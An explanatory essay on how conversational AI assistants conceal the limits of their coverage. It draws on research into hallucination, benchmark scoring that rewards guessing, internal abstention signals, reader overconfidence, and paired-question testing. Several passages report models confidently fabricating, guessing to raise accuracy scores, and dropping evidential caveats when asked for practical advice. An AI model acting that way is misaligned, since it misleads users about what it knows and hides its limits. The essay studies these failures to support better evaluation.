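# How conversational interfaces hide the limits of an assistant's coverage

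## What coverage means and how reference works show its limits

A conversational assistant is a computer system that people converse with in ordinary language, by typing or speaking. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best known, and banks, shops and government offices run narrower ones. Present-day assistants are built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The assistant is the whole product, which includes the model, the operator's instructions, the documents and tools it can use, and the screen. Many assistants also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a collection or the web and passes them to the model with the question, so that the model can use them to write its answer.

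An assistant's coverage is the set of questions and tasks it can handle reliably. Every assistant's coverage has a limit, beyond which the assistant lacks the knowledge, sources, tools or permission to do what someone asks. Books and catalogues have limits too, but theirs are usually easier to see, especially when a person looks up something that isn't there.

In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin disease and named it bixonimania. Its supposed causes were too much screen time and too much eye rubbing. According to Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, the team then uploaded two fake studies of the disease to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review.

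Suppose someone with sore eyes comes across the word *bixonimania*, the name of a disease that a researcher made up to test AI, and wants to know what it means. The index of a handbook of skin diseases goes from *bites* to *blackheads* with nothing in between. A printed encyclopedia has no entry for the word either, and a library catalogue returns zero records. Wikipedia shows a notice when no article exists under the title searched for. A chatbot, however, returns medical prose. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* recounts that several popular chatbots presented bixonimania as a real condition.

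The team had planted material for the models to pick up, so the software didn't invent this from nothing. Still, the person with sore eyes would have found nothing in four sources and a confident paragraph in the fifth.

### How a reference work shows its extent

Those blanks follow from how the works are built, so nobody had to think of bixonimania in advance to produce them. Alphabetical order gives every possible entry exactly one place, so a reader can go to that place and find it empty. An index does the same for subjects too small to have a chapter. A contents list shows the whole book at once, so a reader who wants advice on greenhouses can see that none of a gardening manual's twelve chapters is about them and put the book back. The edition date limits how recent the contents can be. A tax guide from 2019 cannot contain the rates for 2024, and a reader can tell this without checking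 each entry.

The essay *Putting knowledge in its place* makes a related comparison. A chatbot answered a question about condensation well, but Wikipedia's article on condensation has a table of all the changes between states of matter, with a separate name for each direction, so a reader who came for one sees the others. In another example, ChatGPT explained how to make an image fade in using Svelte, a toolkit for building websites. The contents list of Svelte's documentation also showed the other available transitions and a separate animation module that the programmer hadn't known to ask about. The essay likens asking a chatbot follow-up questions to searching a dark room with a flashlight that comes on for a second at a time. Its subject is missing context rather than missing answers, but a person who cannot see what surrounds an answer has little chance of seeing where the chatbot's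 coverage ends.

Wikipedia also marks gaps before anyone looks for them. According to its page-creation guide, a link to an existing article is normally blue, and a link to an unwritten page is red. Editors use the red links as a work list. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2014), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers, gave the example of two requested articles on Kenyan subjects, Leviathan Cave and Fred Kubai. Six existing articles linked to Kubai and none linked to the cave, which suggested that the Kubai article should be written first.

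*The Collaborative Organization of Knowledge* (Spinellis and Louridas, 2008) used 28.2 million revisions of the English Wikipedia to count articles that were missing or marked as stubs, meaning unfinished. From 2003 to 2006, there were about 1.8 of these for every complete article, and the ratio held steady while the encyclopedia grew from 140,000 entries to 1.4 million. Most new articles appeared within a month of the first link to them, and the same person made that link and started the article in only 3% of cases. At least in Wikipedia's early years, then, contributors usually filled gaps that someone else had made visible.

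### Gaps that reference works hide

Reference works also hide some of their gaps. When a subject is missing from an index, the reader can't tell why. The author may have thought it unimportant, never heard of it, or filed it under another name. A reader who looks for *heart attack* in an index that uses only *myocardial infarction* finds nothing, though the book may cover the subject at length. Existing entries can mislead as well. A short article on a drug may omit the one interaction that matters to the person reading it, and nothing on the page marks the omission. Red links are incomplete too, since one appears only where an editor thought to make a link. Spinellis and Louridas mention the criticism that Wikipedia's coverage follows the interests of its young, technically minded contributors, and they grant that adding links is also subjective.

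Search engines show the limits of their coverage less clearly. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) gave the name "data void" to a search term for which the relevant material is scarce, absent or deeply problematic. A random string of letters will probably return nothing, which makes the gap obvious. Gaps are harder to notice for terms that fall between that string and a widely covered topic like "basketball". When Golebiewski and boyd searched for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, both Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results. Most of the front page consisted of pages that weather, directory and property sites generate automatically for every town in the country. The count suggested plenty of material, and only someone who read the page would notice how little there was. On Bing, fewer than 3% of searches lead anyone to the second page.

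When a search has few relevant results, people can also manipulate them easily. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a Baptist church in Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town that hardly anyone had searched for. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were trying to link the town and the gunman's name to "Antifa", the militant anti-fascist movement, because they knew search engines had almost nothing better to rank. They influenced the first page of results and got the word into the search suggestions. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but the search page cut off the headline before the attribution.

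The objection is right, then, that a static work seldom shows why something is missing or whether what it does contain is any good. But readers still get some useful information. A reader who finds no entry knows not to rely on that source for that question, and a reader who finds only a few search results can at least see which sites they come from. A results page would have shown the two bixonimania papers as two papers, whereas a chat reply could state their contents as medical fact.

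### Kinds of limit

A printed book's main limit is the material it doesn't contain, but an assistant can have several kinds of limits, and a single request may run into more than one.

| Limit | A request that falls past it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The history of a village festival that almost nobody has written about |
| Date | This morning's exchange rate, when the model's training text ended last year and it has no web access |
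| Place or jurisdiction | A Scottish tenant's question about eviction, put to an assistant built on English housing law |
| Language | A question in Welsh, when the assistant works reliably only in English |
| Source collection | A question about parental leave, when the staff handbook that the assistant searches has no page on it |
| Tools and memory | "Move the appointment we discussed last week", when the assistant has neither a link to the calendar nor a record of past conversations |
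| Policy | A request for a diagnosis, when the pharmacy that runs the assistant has ruled diagnoses out |

The pharmacy's assistant might be able to write a plausible diagnosis, but the pharmacy's policy is that it will not, whereas in the table's other rows the assistant cannot do the task, or cannot do it reliably. Users need to know which kind of limit they have met because it determines what they should do next. The tenant needs a Scottish source, the employee should write to the personnel office, and the person with the appointment should open the calendar. Someone who has met a policy gains nothing by rephrasing the question. Someone who mistakes a missing document for a policy may wrongly conclude that the answer is off limits everywhere.

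Print has long had conventions for showing some of these limits. Title pages commonly give the date and often the jurisdiction, and readers can see the language at a glance. Print has no convention for showing which tools an assistant has, because handbooks don't perform tasks such as moving an appointment.

### From habitability to fluent replies

Designers of computer systems faced the problem of invisible limits decades before chatbots. In the 1960s, researchers wanted people to question computers in English. No program could accept all of English, so each accepted some part of it, and users had to discover which part. Watt (1968), in *Habitability*, called a restricted language "habitable" if people can express themselves in it without straying into sentences it doesn't allow. Watt saw that this was difficult even for a narrow subject, because the set of all English sentences suited to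 that subject is too large for a program to accept. Designers had to cut the set down a great deal while keeping it comfortable to use.

Early question-answering programs often handled one request but failed on a similar one. *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors* (Tennant, 1980) lists twelve similar-looking requests to PLANES, a program that answered questions from a database of aircraft flights and maintenance, and invites readers to guess which ones it handled correctly. PLANES handled five. It could count the maintenances "performed" in a given week but not the flights that a plane "performed" in May, because its builders had tied that verb to maintenance. LADDER, a naval database program, could give the distance between the ship PECOS and Honolulu but not between Honolulu and PECOS.

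Tennant distinguished conceptual coverage, which concerns what a system can deal with at all, from linguistic coverage, which concerns the wordings it can interpret. The two kinds of failure could look the same to users, so someone whose question failed couldn't tell whether to rephrase it or give up. Published tests could also obscure the difference. LUNAR, a system for lunar geologists, handled 78% of 111 requests at a scientific conference, but the organisers had screened out questions that went beyond its database. Tennant pointed out that the result therefore mainly measured LUNAR's linguistic coverage.

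Voice assistants brought the same difficulty to millions of phones. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of Apple's Siri, Google Now or Microsoft's Cortana. Half said they did not know what their assistant could do. Some felt overwhelmed by the possibilities, and others assumed there were hardly any. Most learned through failure. After an important task had gone wrong a few times, usually between two and six, people stopped trying it and kept the assistant for alarms and reminders. Less technical users tended to blame themselves. Siri's built-in jokes made matters worse because they led people to expect it to be clever in other ways, while people who used Google Now treated it as voice search and had more accurate expectations. Interviews with 14 volunteers, mostly British and mostly men, cannot establish how common these experiences were,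 but they show how the gap between expectation and performance arose.

When an assistant could not carry out a request, it often showed a page of web results instead. Everyone Luger and Sellen interviewed regarded this as a failure, but the two researchers noted that it also showed that the system was having trouble. They asked designers to find ways to convey a system's limits at times other than when it visibly fails.

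Instead, visible breakdowns became rare. Older assistants typically sorted each request into one of a fixed list of purposes, such as setting a timer or reporting the weather, and apologised or searched the web when nothing on the list matched. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* that assistants built on language models avoid this recognition problem. In Tennant's terms, linguistic coverage became nearly complete while conceptual coverage remained limited. Linguistic coverage was not fully complete, however. In *It's Not under the Lamppost*, Doran and Dahl (2024) tested both older voice assistants and early generative ones with simple requests and found large gaps. One assistant, asked whether the day was Monday or Tuesday, gave the time. Doran and Dahl add that such gaps are hard to find in records of ordinary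 use, because people learn to ask only for what works.

But a nonsensical reply at least makes the user suspicious. A language model produces a likely continuation whether or not it has relevant knowledge, and the result usually reads well. In April 2025 Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, made up the saying "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and searched Google for it, followed by the word "meaning". The AI-written summary above the search results interpreted it to mean that good intentions cannot stop a large, destructive event. Nobody had planted anything this time. In 2015 the same request to a phone would probably have returned a list of web pages. Later models may well do better with invented proverbs.

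Experience doesn't seem to make up for the lost signal. Degachi and colleagues watched 16 regular users of chat-based search carry out four search tasks. Most of the users rated their own technical knowledge highly. Most had too abstract an idea of the system to explain why a particular search produced the results it did, and some thought of its sources as both a loose mass of text and an orderly database. Many compensated by switching between the chat and an ordinary web search.

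A source that looks like a reference work can also hide its limits. Halupedia, a website launched in 2026, looks like an encyclopedia, with articles, footnotes and links between entries, but it has no missing pages. Landymore's *A Deranged New Wikipedia Clone Is Made Entirely of Surreal AI Hallucinations* describes how a language model writes each entry when a visitor first clicks on the link to it. The site's makers are open about the joke on the homepage. Past the homepage, a reader can follow links from the Great Pigeon Census of 1887 to the learned society behind it and keep going without ever reaching a red link that marks a missing page.

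## Why a chat answer looks the same inside and outside coverage

Halupedia never runs out of pages because a language model has no equivalent of a missing entry in an alphabetical index. When someone types a question, the model computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again. These steps are the same whether the model is writing that Paris is the capital of France or making up a birthday for someone who never appears in its training text. No step checks a list of known facts, so none can return "not found". The model can write "I don't know", but only if those words are a likely continuation.

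In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

All three replies were in the requested format, and all three dates were wrong. Date formats follow a pattern that a model can learn from examples, but nothing about a person's name indicates when that person was born. Kalai and colleagues built a proof on this difference. They imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and use the language model to sort it by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove a lower limit on how often the same model will write something false:

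share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of statements missorted − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid replies to a question, and E is the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and the first stage of training tends to make it small. When both terms are small, mainly the missorting term remains. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore also write false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

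A second result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed.

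The theorem does not explain why models invent references, which is one of their best-known failures. People mention books and articles in many places, so few references should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, which may well be right but is a separate explanation from the theorem.

In practice, rarity does seem to affect how much models fabricate. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built from concepts that don't exist, cites several earlier studies in which models fabricated more about concepts that appeared less often in their training text. In its own tests, models treated nonexistent concepts much as they treated rare ones, whereas an index separates the two cleanly.

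Writing one word at a time doesn't alone explain why a chat answer looks the same inside and outside coverage. As Kalai and colleagues point out, people also speak one word at a time, and their proof covers any model fitted to a body of text, however it produces its output. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also has evidence that its models can plan well beyond the next word. These models don't look answers up, so a gap in coverage produces no signal of its own, but this doesn't explain why a model so often answers confidently when it could have abstained. Retrieval adds a lookup that can return nothing, but the model still writes the reply.

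### Tests that reward a guess

After the first stage, developers train a model further, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this further training because of how developers score them.

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Over a hundred questions on which a model has a 20% chance of being right, always guessing earns about 20 points and produces about 80 wrong answers, while always abstaining earns no points and produces no wrong answers. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, even if it is only 1%.

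In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) checked the rules of ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

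Researchers asked two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test twice, first without any added instructions and then with a note that only correct answers earned credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
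| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini on the bare questions, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, so its lower score on the bare questions came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

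Another experiment tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but also removed some correct ones. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% and Grok's from 49% to 36%. All four models scored better with the safeguard when each wrong answer lost a point, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

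The arithmetic is simple and anyone can read the benchmarks' rules, but it is harder to establish that the scoring causes models to guess. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for these scores throughout a model's development. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training one model under the usual scoring and another under a different rule, then comparing how often each guessed. GPT-5-mini also complicates their claim, because OpenAI released it even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy, so developers can evidently resist the pressure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the research, claims only that evaluations encourage guessing and grants that they don't directly cause hallucinations.

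*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some errors under any scoring system, and that scoring then amplifies them. Kalai and colleagues agree about the first stage of training, since this follows from their own theorem. But they would reply that a model that lacks knowledge can abstain instead of making a false statement.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes a second route to the same behaviour. In one common kind of training, people judge a model's replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the judges liked. Judges often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, so a model could learn to bluff even without a benchmark. For a chat assistant, this seems the more direct route, because the judges are rating the kind of prose that users will read.

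Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions will stay unanswerable even as models improve and search the web, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. They expect accuracy scores to keep rewarding guesses at those questions, so the problem may not fade even if models become right nearly all the time.

The paper's own data pose a harder problem for the argument. In some runs, the question came with its scoring rule, which gave 75% or 90% of a point for abstaining. All four models abstained more as that credit rose. But without the safeguard, they still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. If the models had guessed only because guessing raised their scores, they should have stopped when it no longer did. Training may have made them so prone to guessing that stating the scoring rule can't undo it. Or they may be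 poor at estimating which of their answers are right.

### Signals inside the model

Several research groups have looked inside models for the point at which they settle on answering rather than abstaining. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, and were surprised to find that it declines by default. The model had no information about the name Michael Batkin and, when asked which sport he plays, declined to say. The researchers found a group of activity patterns inside the model that push it towards declining and seem to switch on for any question put to it as an assistant. When they asked about Michael Jordan, other patterns, which respond to familiar names and known answers, suppressed that group, and the model answered "basketball". When they artificially switched on the known-answer patterns during the Batkin question, the model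 named a sport, apparently at random.

This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but has no reliable answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. The familiar name had apparently weakened the default to decline. Claude answered the same question about a less prominent researcher by saying that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. If this holds more widely, the riskiest questions are about obscure details of well-known subjects, where users also have the least reason to suspect a gap.

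The experiments used only a few prompts on one model. Getting clear effects required pushing the patterns much harder than they normally run, and switching on the patterns for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline the Jordan question. The paper describes the mechanism as part of the explanation.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied more models, though smaller ones. They tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions sampled from each of three collections. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with text that lacked the information needed. Just before the model wrote its first word, the researchers compared the likeliest opening of an answer with the likeliest opening of an abstention, such as "Unsure". This comparison matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain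 97.6% of the time.

The models leaned more towards answering when a question was answerable. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the lean was stronger for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

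Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Earlier components increased the tendency to answer, and later ones reduced it, often by too little to reverse it. A small separate program that read the activity of these components was right about whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own tendency was. The models therefore contained usable information that their replies did not reflect. Most of that evidence concerns questions that nobody could answer from the material supplied, so it applies more directly to a missing document than to an obscure fact the model never learned.

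The two accounts also differ about what comes first. In Claude, declining was the default and recognition suppressed it, whereas in the ten open models the push to answer came early and the doubt came late. The models, questions and methods all differed, so both accounts may be right about what they examined.

Refusing on policy grounds may use some of the same internal mechanisms as abstaining. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) tested mainly Qwen3-4B, but also Llama-3.2-3B, both small open models. They wrote pairs of questions that differed in one detail, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. They computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two questions across 64 pairs, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. At some of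 the middle layers, adding it made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

They did the same for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests. A difference computed from one kind of question also changed how often the model declined the other kinds, which suggests a shared component. Adding it also made the model refuse ordinary questions unnecessarily. If larger models work the same way, training an assistant to be stricter about harm could also change how readily it admits ignorance, though the study did not test training.

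### What readers can tell from the text

Users see none of this internal activity. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the person reading its answer. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini on trivia. They computed the model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it assigned. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not the computed confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

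The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States with a median age of 34, and each saw 40 questions. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the models' default explanations. The last two columns below show how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Questions | Answers correct | Model's confidence higher for the correct answer | Readers' confidence higher for the correct answer |
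|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 63% | 78% | 59% |

Readers did only a little better than guessing, whichever model wrote the text. They were also too confident overall. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' stated confidence differed from the actual share of correct answers by about 29 percentage points on average. The gap was no smaller for people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic.

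The second experiment, with the other 179 participants, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase about certainty, in about nine words. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the third version. But the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, they gave the correct one higher confidence 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the third version, a difference too small to count as evidence. They did trust an answer less when it began with an admission of doubt.

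Most participants had little relevant knowledge of their own. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also answered the question themselves after reading the model's explanation, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on those same questions.

Some features of the design probably widened the gap. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so people saw far more failures than they would in a typical session, and anyone who expected a generally competent system was bound to be overconfident. The models also generated each explanation in response to a second prompt, after they had answered, and asking for an explanation of an answer tends to produce an argument for it. All three models are now old. The finding that readers could barely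 tell right answers from wrong ones depends less on the choice of questions than the size of their overconfidence does, and it was almost the same for all three models.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses, though they tested neither, about why a model with a fairly good internal estimate of whether its answer is correct would write text that conceals it. The first is that human judges tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may make models overly convincing. The second is that once a model has produced an answer, it may write whatever fits that answer best.

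### The text box and the pull towards helpfulness

Most chat assistants open on an empty text box, which looks the same whether or not the assistant covers English housing law. The empty box plausibly encourages requests the assistant can't handle. Half of the regular users Luger and Sellen interviewed didn't know what their voice assistants could do, which is consistent with this inference. But those users were talking to phones, and the interviews didn't isolate the effect of any screen.

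The commercial motive is also an inference. A company presumably gains when its assistant answers more requests, because a person who gets a refusal may try a competitor. None of the studies above measured revenue or how many users came back. OpenAI's published rules for its models, as Kalai and colleagues describe them, rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, which favours abstaining over bluffing. There is better evidence for pressure from benchmarks and human judges' preferences.

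*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a request for practical help changes what a model leaves out. Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI. In each, two things were correlated, but the evidence could not show that one had caused the other. Okumura ran 480 trials with four models from 2026 (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), half with an academic framing and half as requests for practical advice.

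The models' replies included a warning that the evidence was insufficient 91.7% to 100% of the time when the prompt had an academic framing. That fell to between 6.7% and 18.3% when the prompt asked for practical advice. When a practical prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, one reply in 200 included the warning.

Okumura suggests that training for helpfulness suppresses the caution, but the experiment recorded only what the models wrote. Recommending something is also a different task from scrutinizing it, and a human consultant asked for a recommendation might drop the caveats too. The working paper covers only claims about cause and effect, and an assistant may lack evidence for other kinds of claims.

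The models could still give the warning when Okumura followed the practical advice with one sentence asking them to reconsider it in terms of cause and effect. It appeared in 71.4% to 100% of the new replies, depending on the model. A manager who had read only the first reply would have had little reason to ask the model to reconsider.

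## Testing how often an assistant admits a gap

If readers can barely tell a right answer from a wrong one, their complaints are a poor guide to where an assistant's coverage ends. The assistant's operators have to test it with questions they already know it can't answer. This requires a few hundred questions and people to read the replies, but no access to the model's internals.

### Writing questions in pairs

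Suppose a city council runs an assistant that answers from the council's website. For each question the website answers, a tester writes a very similar question that the website doesn't answer.

| Why the twin has no proper answer | Answerable question | Unanswerable twin |
|---|---|---|
| The page is missing | What does a replacement library card cost? | What does a replacement allotment key cost? |
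| The premise is false | Why did the council close Elm Road library? (It closed in May.) | Why did the council close Mill Road library? (It is still open.) |
| The place is outside the city | Which day is bin day in Northfield? | Which day is bin day in the next village? |
| The fact is too recent | Which roads did the council close for last year's marathon? | Which roads have roadworks this morning? |
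| The question lacks a detail | Does an adult who lives alone get a council tax discount? | Do I get a council tax discount? |

Each question the assistant can answer is paired with a similar one it can't. Without this pairing, an assistant could do well by declining everything, which admits every gap, or by answering everything, which never turns away a question it could have handled. Both strategies score zero if passing a pair requires answering the first question correctly and admitting the gap in the second. An assistant that chose at random whether to answer or decline, with equal odds, would pass at most a quarter of the pairs.

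The answerable half also helps identify an assistant that contradicts people too readily, a habit that a test made up only of false premises would reward. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports that when Google's Gemini was asked why NASA astronauts were stuck in space, it replied that they had not been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

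Public tests seldom use pairs, but one from Stanford comes close. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reporting in six languages and put them to six chatbot models with web search in February 2026. They also altered facts in some questions, as a person who only vaguely remembered the news might. Models that answered 88% to 96% of the unaltered questions correctly got only 19% to 70% of the altered ones right, and the weakest accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. The model that noticed false premises most often, 80% of the time, came second in accuracy on the altered questions. The most accurate model noticed only 59% but was better at finding the right source. A tester should therefore record separately whether a reply challenges the premise and whether it supplies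 the correct fact.

Multiple choice is a poor format for finding gaps, because the options imply that an answer exists. It also raises scores. When Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions with and without options, accuracy was 16% to 17% lower on average without them.

The tester should ask the finished assistant each question in a new conversation, with its real instructions and sources in place. Public collections such as AbstentionBench can supply general unanswerable questions, but only someone who knows the council's website can write the allotment-key question. Records of real chats are a better source for questions about tools that users wrongly assume the assistant has.

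### Sorting the replies

Four labels are enough, provided that the testers agree on their meaning before they read any replies.

| Label | Answerable: "What does a replacement library card cost?" | Unanswerable: "Why did the council close Mill Road library?" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The correct fee | A correction: the library is still open |
| Wrong | Some other fee | Reasons for the closure |
| Partial | The correct fee, without the exemption for children | Reasons for the closure, then a note that no source confirms it |
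| Declined | "I don't have that information" | "I don't have information about a closure" |

"Declined" means an unneeded refusal in the first column and a good result in the second, so the columns need separate totals. A combined total would hide how often the assistant admits a gap. Testers should also note whether the assistant declined because it lacked the knowledge or because of a policy, since only the former counts as admitting a gap.

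Testers should keep the partial label, though they will be tempted to drop it. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American public radio network NPR, describes a question about whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The reply did caution that official confirmation was lacking, but not until the sixth paragraph. The partial label fits because the reply included a warning, but someone who stopped reading after two paragraphs would have missed it.

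### How much a small count can prove

If the assistant declines none of 300 unanswerable questions, its true rate of declining might still be above zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no declines would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, so the tester can put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of tries when an event never occurs. For 30 questions with no declines, the upper limit is about 10%.

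The calculation assumes that each question is drawn independently from the kind users ask, so 300 rewordings of the allotment-key question count as closer to one question than to 300.

When a test produces thousands of replies, people can't read them all, so testers use software to sort them. The software also makes mistakes, and when abstentions are rare, its errors can outnumber the abstentions. The largest test of government information is an example.

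### Eleven models on British government rules

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, February 2026) introduced CitizenQuery-UK, from the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation. A language model wrote 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the UK government's website, on subjects such as benefits, tax and childcare. The researchers put 7,355 of the questions to seven models, and a sample of 500 to four ChatGPT models. In the main, "zero-shot" condition, the models saw no example answers and had no web search, so they answered from what they had learned in training.

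Abstention rates ranged from 0% for Qwen3-32B to 1.37% for Kimi-K2. A small classifier counted the abstentions, and a manual check found that it mistook about one in 150 valid answers for an abstention, a false-alarm rate of 0.67%. At that rate, a model that gave 7,355 valid answers and never abstained would still be flagged about 49 times. Gemini 3 Flash's 0.80% is about 59 flagged replies, hardly more than the errors alone would produce. Kimi-K2's 1.37% is about 101, of which perhaps half were real. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that only Kimi-K2's rate is clearly above the expected error.

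Even the 0.67% is uncertain. The classifier flagged none of Qwen3-32B's 7,355 replies, which would be unlikely if the false-alarm rate were the same for every model. The rate may depend on how a model phrases its answers. The classifier also flagged a reply only when it was at least 92.5% confident. This threshold reduces false alarms but probably makes it miss some real abstentions, and the researchers don't report how often that happens.

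Replies counted as abstentions if they corrected a mistaken assumption without answering or set out two opposing views, but not if they answered and then suggested seeing an expert. A team using different labels could get different rates from the same replies.

The main reason for caution is that every question had an answer on gov.uk, so a perfect model would never have abstained. Low abstention is a fault here only where the answers were wrong, and some were. The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how many of its claims the reference answer supported and how much of the reference answer it covered. Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. For nine of the eleven models the median was above 0.9, so most of their replies were good and a minority were much worse.

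"I don't know" would have been more helpful than those poor replies. In its summary, the Open Data Institute (ODI) describes reluctance to admit ignorance as a general failing of the models. The data support a narrower claim, that the models rarely declined to answer even though a minority of their answers were poor. CitizenQuery-UK included only questions that gov.uk covers, so it cannot show how a model behaves on questions outside that coverage. Its results also don't carry over to GOV.UK Chat, the government's own assistant, which retrieves official pages before it answers.

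The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University also used questions that had answers, but the results were far worse. In March 2025 it asked eight AI search tools to identify news articles from excerpts. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that Perplexity had the lowest share of wrong answers, 37%, and that ChatGPT Search, the only tool that answered all 200 queries, was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%. A tool that never declines and is wrong more than half the time is plainly failing to show a limit, even though the right answer exists. But tracing an excerpt to its source is an unusual request, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the same tools mislead people who ask for the news itself.

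### Fewer refusals in news tests

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested chatbots regularly since 2024. Its auditors choose false claims that are circulating and write three prompts for each. The August 2025 round used ten claims and tested each with a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

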